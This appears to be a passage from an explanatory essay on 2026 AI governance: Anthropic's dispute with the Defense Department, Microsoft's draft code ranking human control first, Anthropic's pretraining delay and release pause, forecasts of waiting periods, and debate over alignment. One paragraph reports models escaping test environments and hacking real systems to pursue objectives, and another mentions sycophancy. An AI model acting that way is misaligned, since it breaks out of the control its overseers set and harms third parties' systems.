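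The customer may also be more powerful than the supplier. In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed publicly over how the department could use Claude, Anthropic's model. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department said it had no interest in either, but would not let a supplier set limits on its lawful operations. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Anthropic later sued. The dispute was mainly about who should decide how the model could be used. A supplier can refuse a use it objects to, but it may lose the customer to a supplier with fewer conditions.

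Some rules are meant to apply whatever the task. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, puts human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of tasks. According to the technology magazine THE Journal, the code would require models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

The order of these priorities matters because, over the summer, models from several leading companies escaped from test environments and in some cases hacked real systems while pursuing an objective. Johnson (2026) describes these incidents in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. A model that consistently put human control first would have stayed inside its test environment and reported that it could not finish the task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned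 for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody yet knows whether its models will behave this way when a rule keeps them from reaching a goal.

### Anthropic's training delay and release pause

A developer can also hold back the model itself. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident had prompted the delay.

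Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, to first improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and responses. It had found that these filters were not good enough for more capable models. A technical fix thus became the condition for a pathway change, here the public's access to a model. Virginia's accuracy rule for police face recognition had a similar structure but relied on a federal test, while Anthropic decides for itself when its filters are good enough.

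Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much the training delay cost. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it were pretending. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The delay could still be expensive, but the rise in share price makes it harder to treat the announcement as proof that the company put safety ahead of its investors.

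Amodei also said that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled these measures in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

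| Measure | Estimate by | How long it postpones a given capability |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| Waiting 14 days with each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; automation of nearly all office work: about 4 weeks |
| Waiting 14 days with each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence: 37 days |
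| Waiting 60 to 90 days with each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; automation of nearly all office work: 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting 60 days with each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence: 126 days |

A six-week delay has so little effect in the model because other research continues. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. All the figures depend on one group's assumptions about how fast AI will speed up its own development, so the second team's results do not independently support the first team's.

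Anthropic also did not give postponing danger as its main reason for the delay. If the company protects its weights much better by January, the six weeks could be worthwhile even if they postpone dangerous capabilities by only two days. Amodei has said that the company could extend the delay if little has improved. To judge the delay, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic had planned to improve and whether it did. The embedded evaluators might be able to report this.

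Amodei would like governments to be able to block the training or release of a model whose safeguards have not kept up with its abilities. He prefers this to limiting the computing power companies use for AI research because the power to block models rewards companies for building better safeguards. Lifland prefers the limit because Amodei's approach requires somebody to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and Lifland thinks the science of assessing these risks is too weak to prevent disputes about that. A limit avoids much of this problem, though it would also slow down a company with excellent safeguards.

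### Whether alignment is a technical fix

Alignment training teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing to help build a weapon. It is a technical fix in the usual sense, since it changes the model while the company keeps building and selling more capable models. People disagree about how much such a fix can achieve.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on how people build and govern it. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he thinks, the risks can become "very small". On this view, alignment training can address the cause of a harm. If a model hacks other companies' computers because of what it learned in training, better training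 removes that cause. Alignment training can also affect uses that no policy foresaw, because the behavior a model learns carries over into every product built on it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects, but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align such a system with high confidence. Making the risk very small would therefore take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. This is closer to the aims of the superintelligence bill than to a six-week delay.

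Both critics think alignment matters, but they object to relying on a fix that does not exist yet while companies keep building the systems that will need it. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this reasoning with rough odds. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well when a careful company leads, and 60 per cent when anyone else does, a careful company that stops alone makes things worse. But its decision might also persuade others to stop. If an international slowdown raised the chance to 95 per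 cent, stopping would be better only if it had more than about a 57 per cent chance of causing one. These numbers are all guesses, but the example shows that two people could agree about how hard alignment is and still disagree about a pause, because they expect different things of other companies and governments.

Another objection, which applies to ordinary products as well as to superintelligence, is that alignment can be no better than the intentions it serves. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, so a GPT-4o that followed them more closely would have been better for its users. But the owner of a companion app may want people to chat for as long as possible, and training a model to serve that aim more faithfully would make the app harder to give up.
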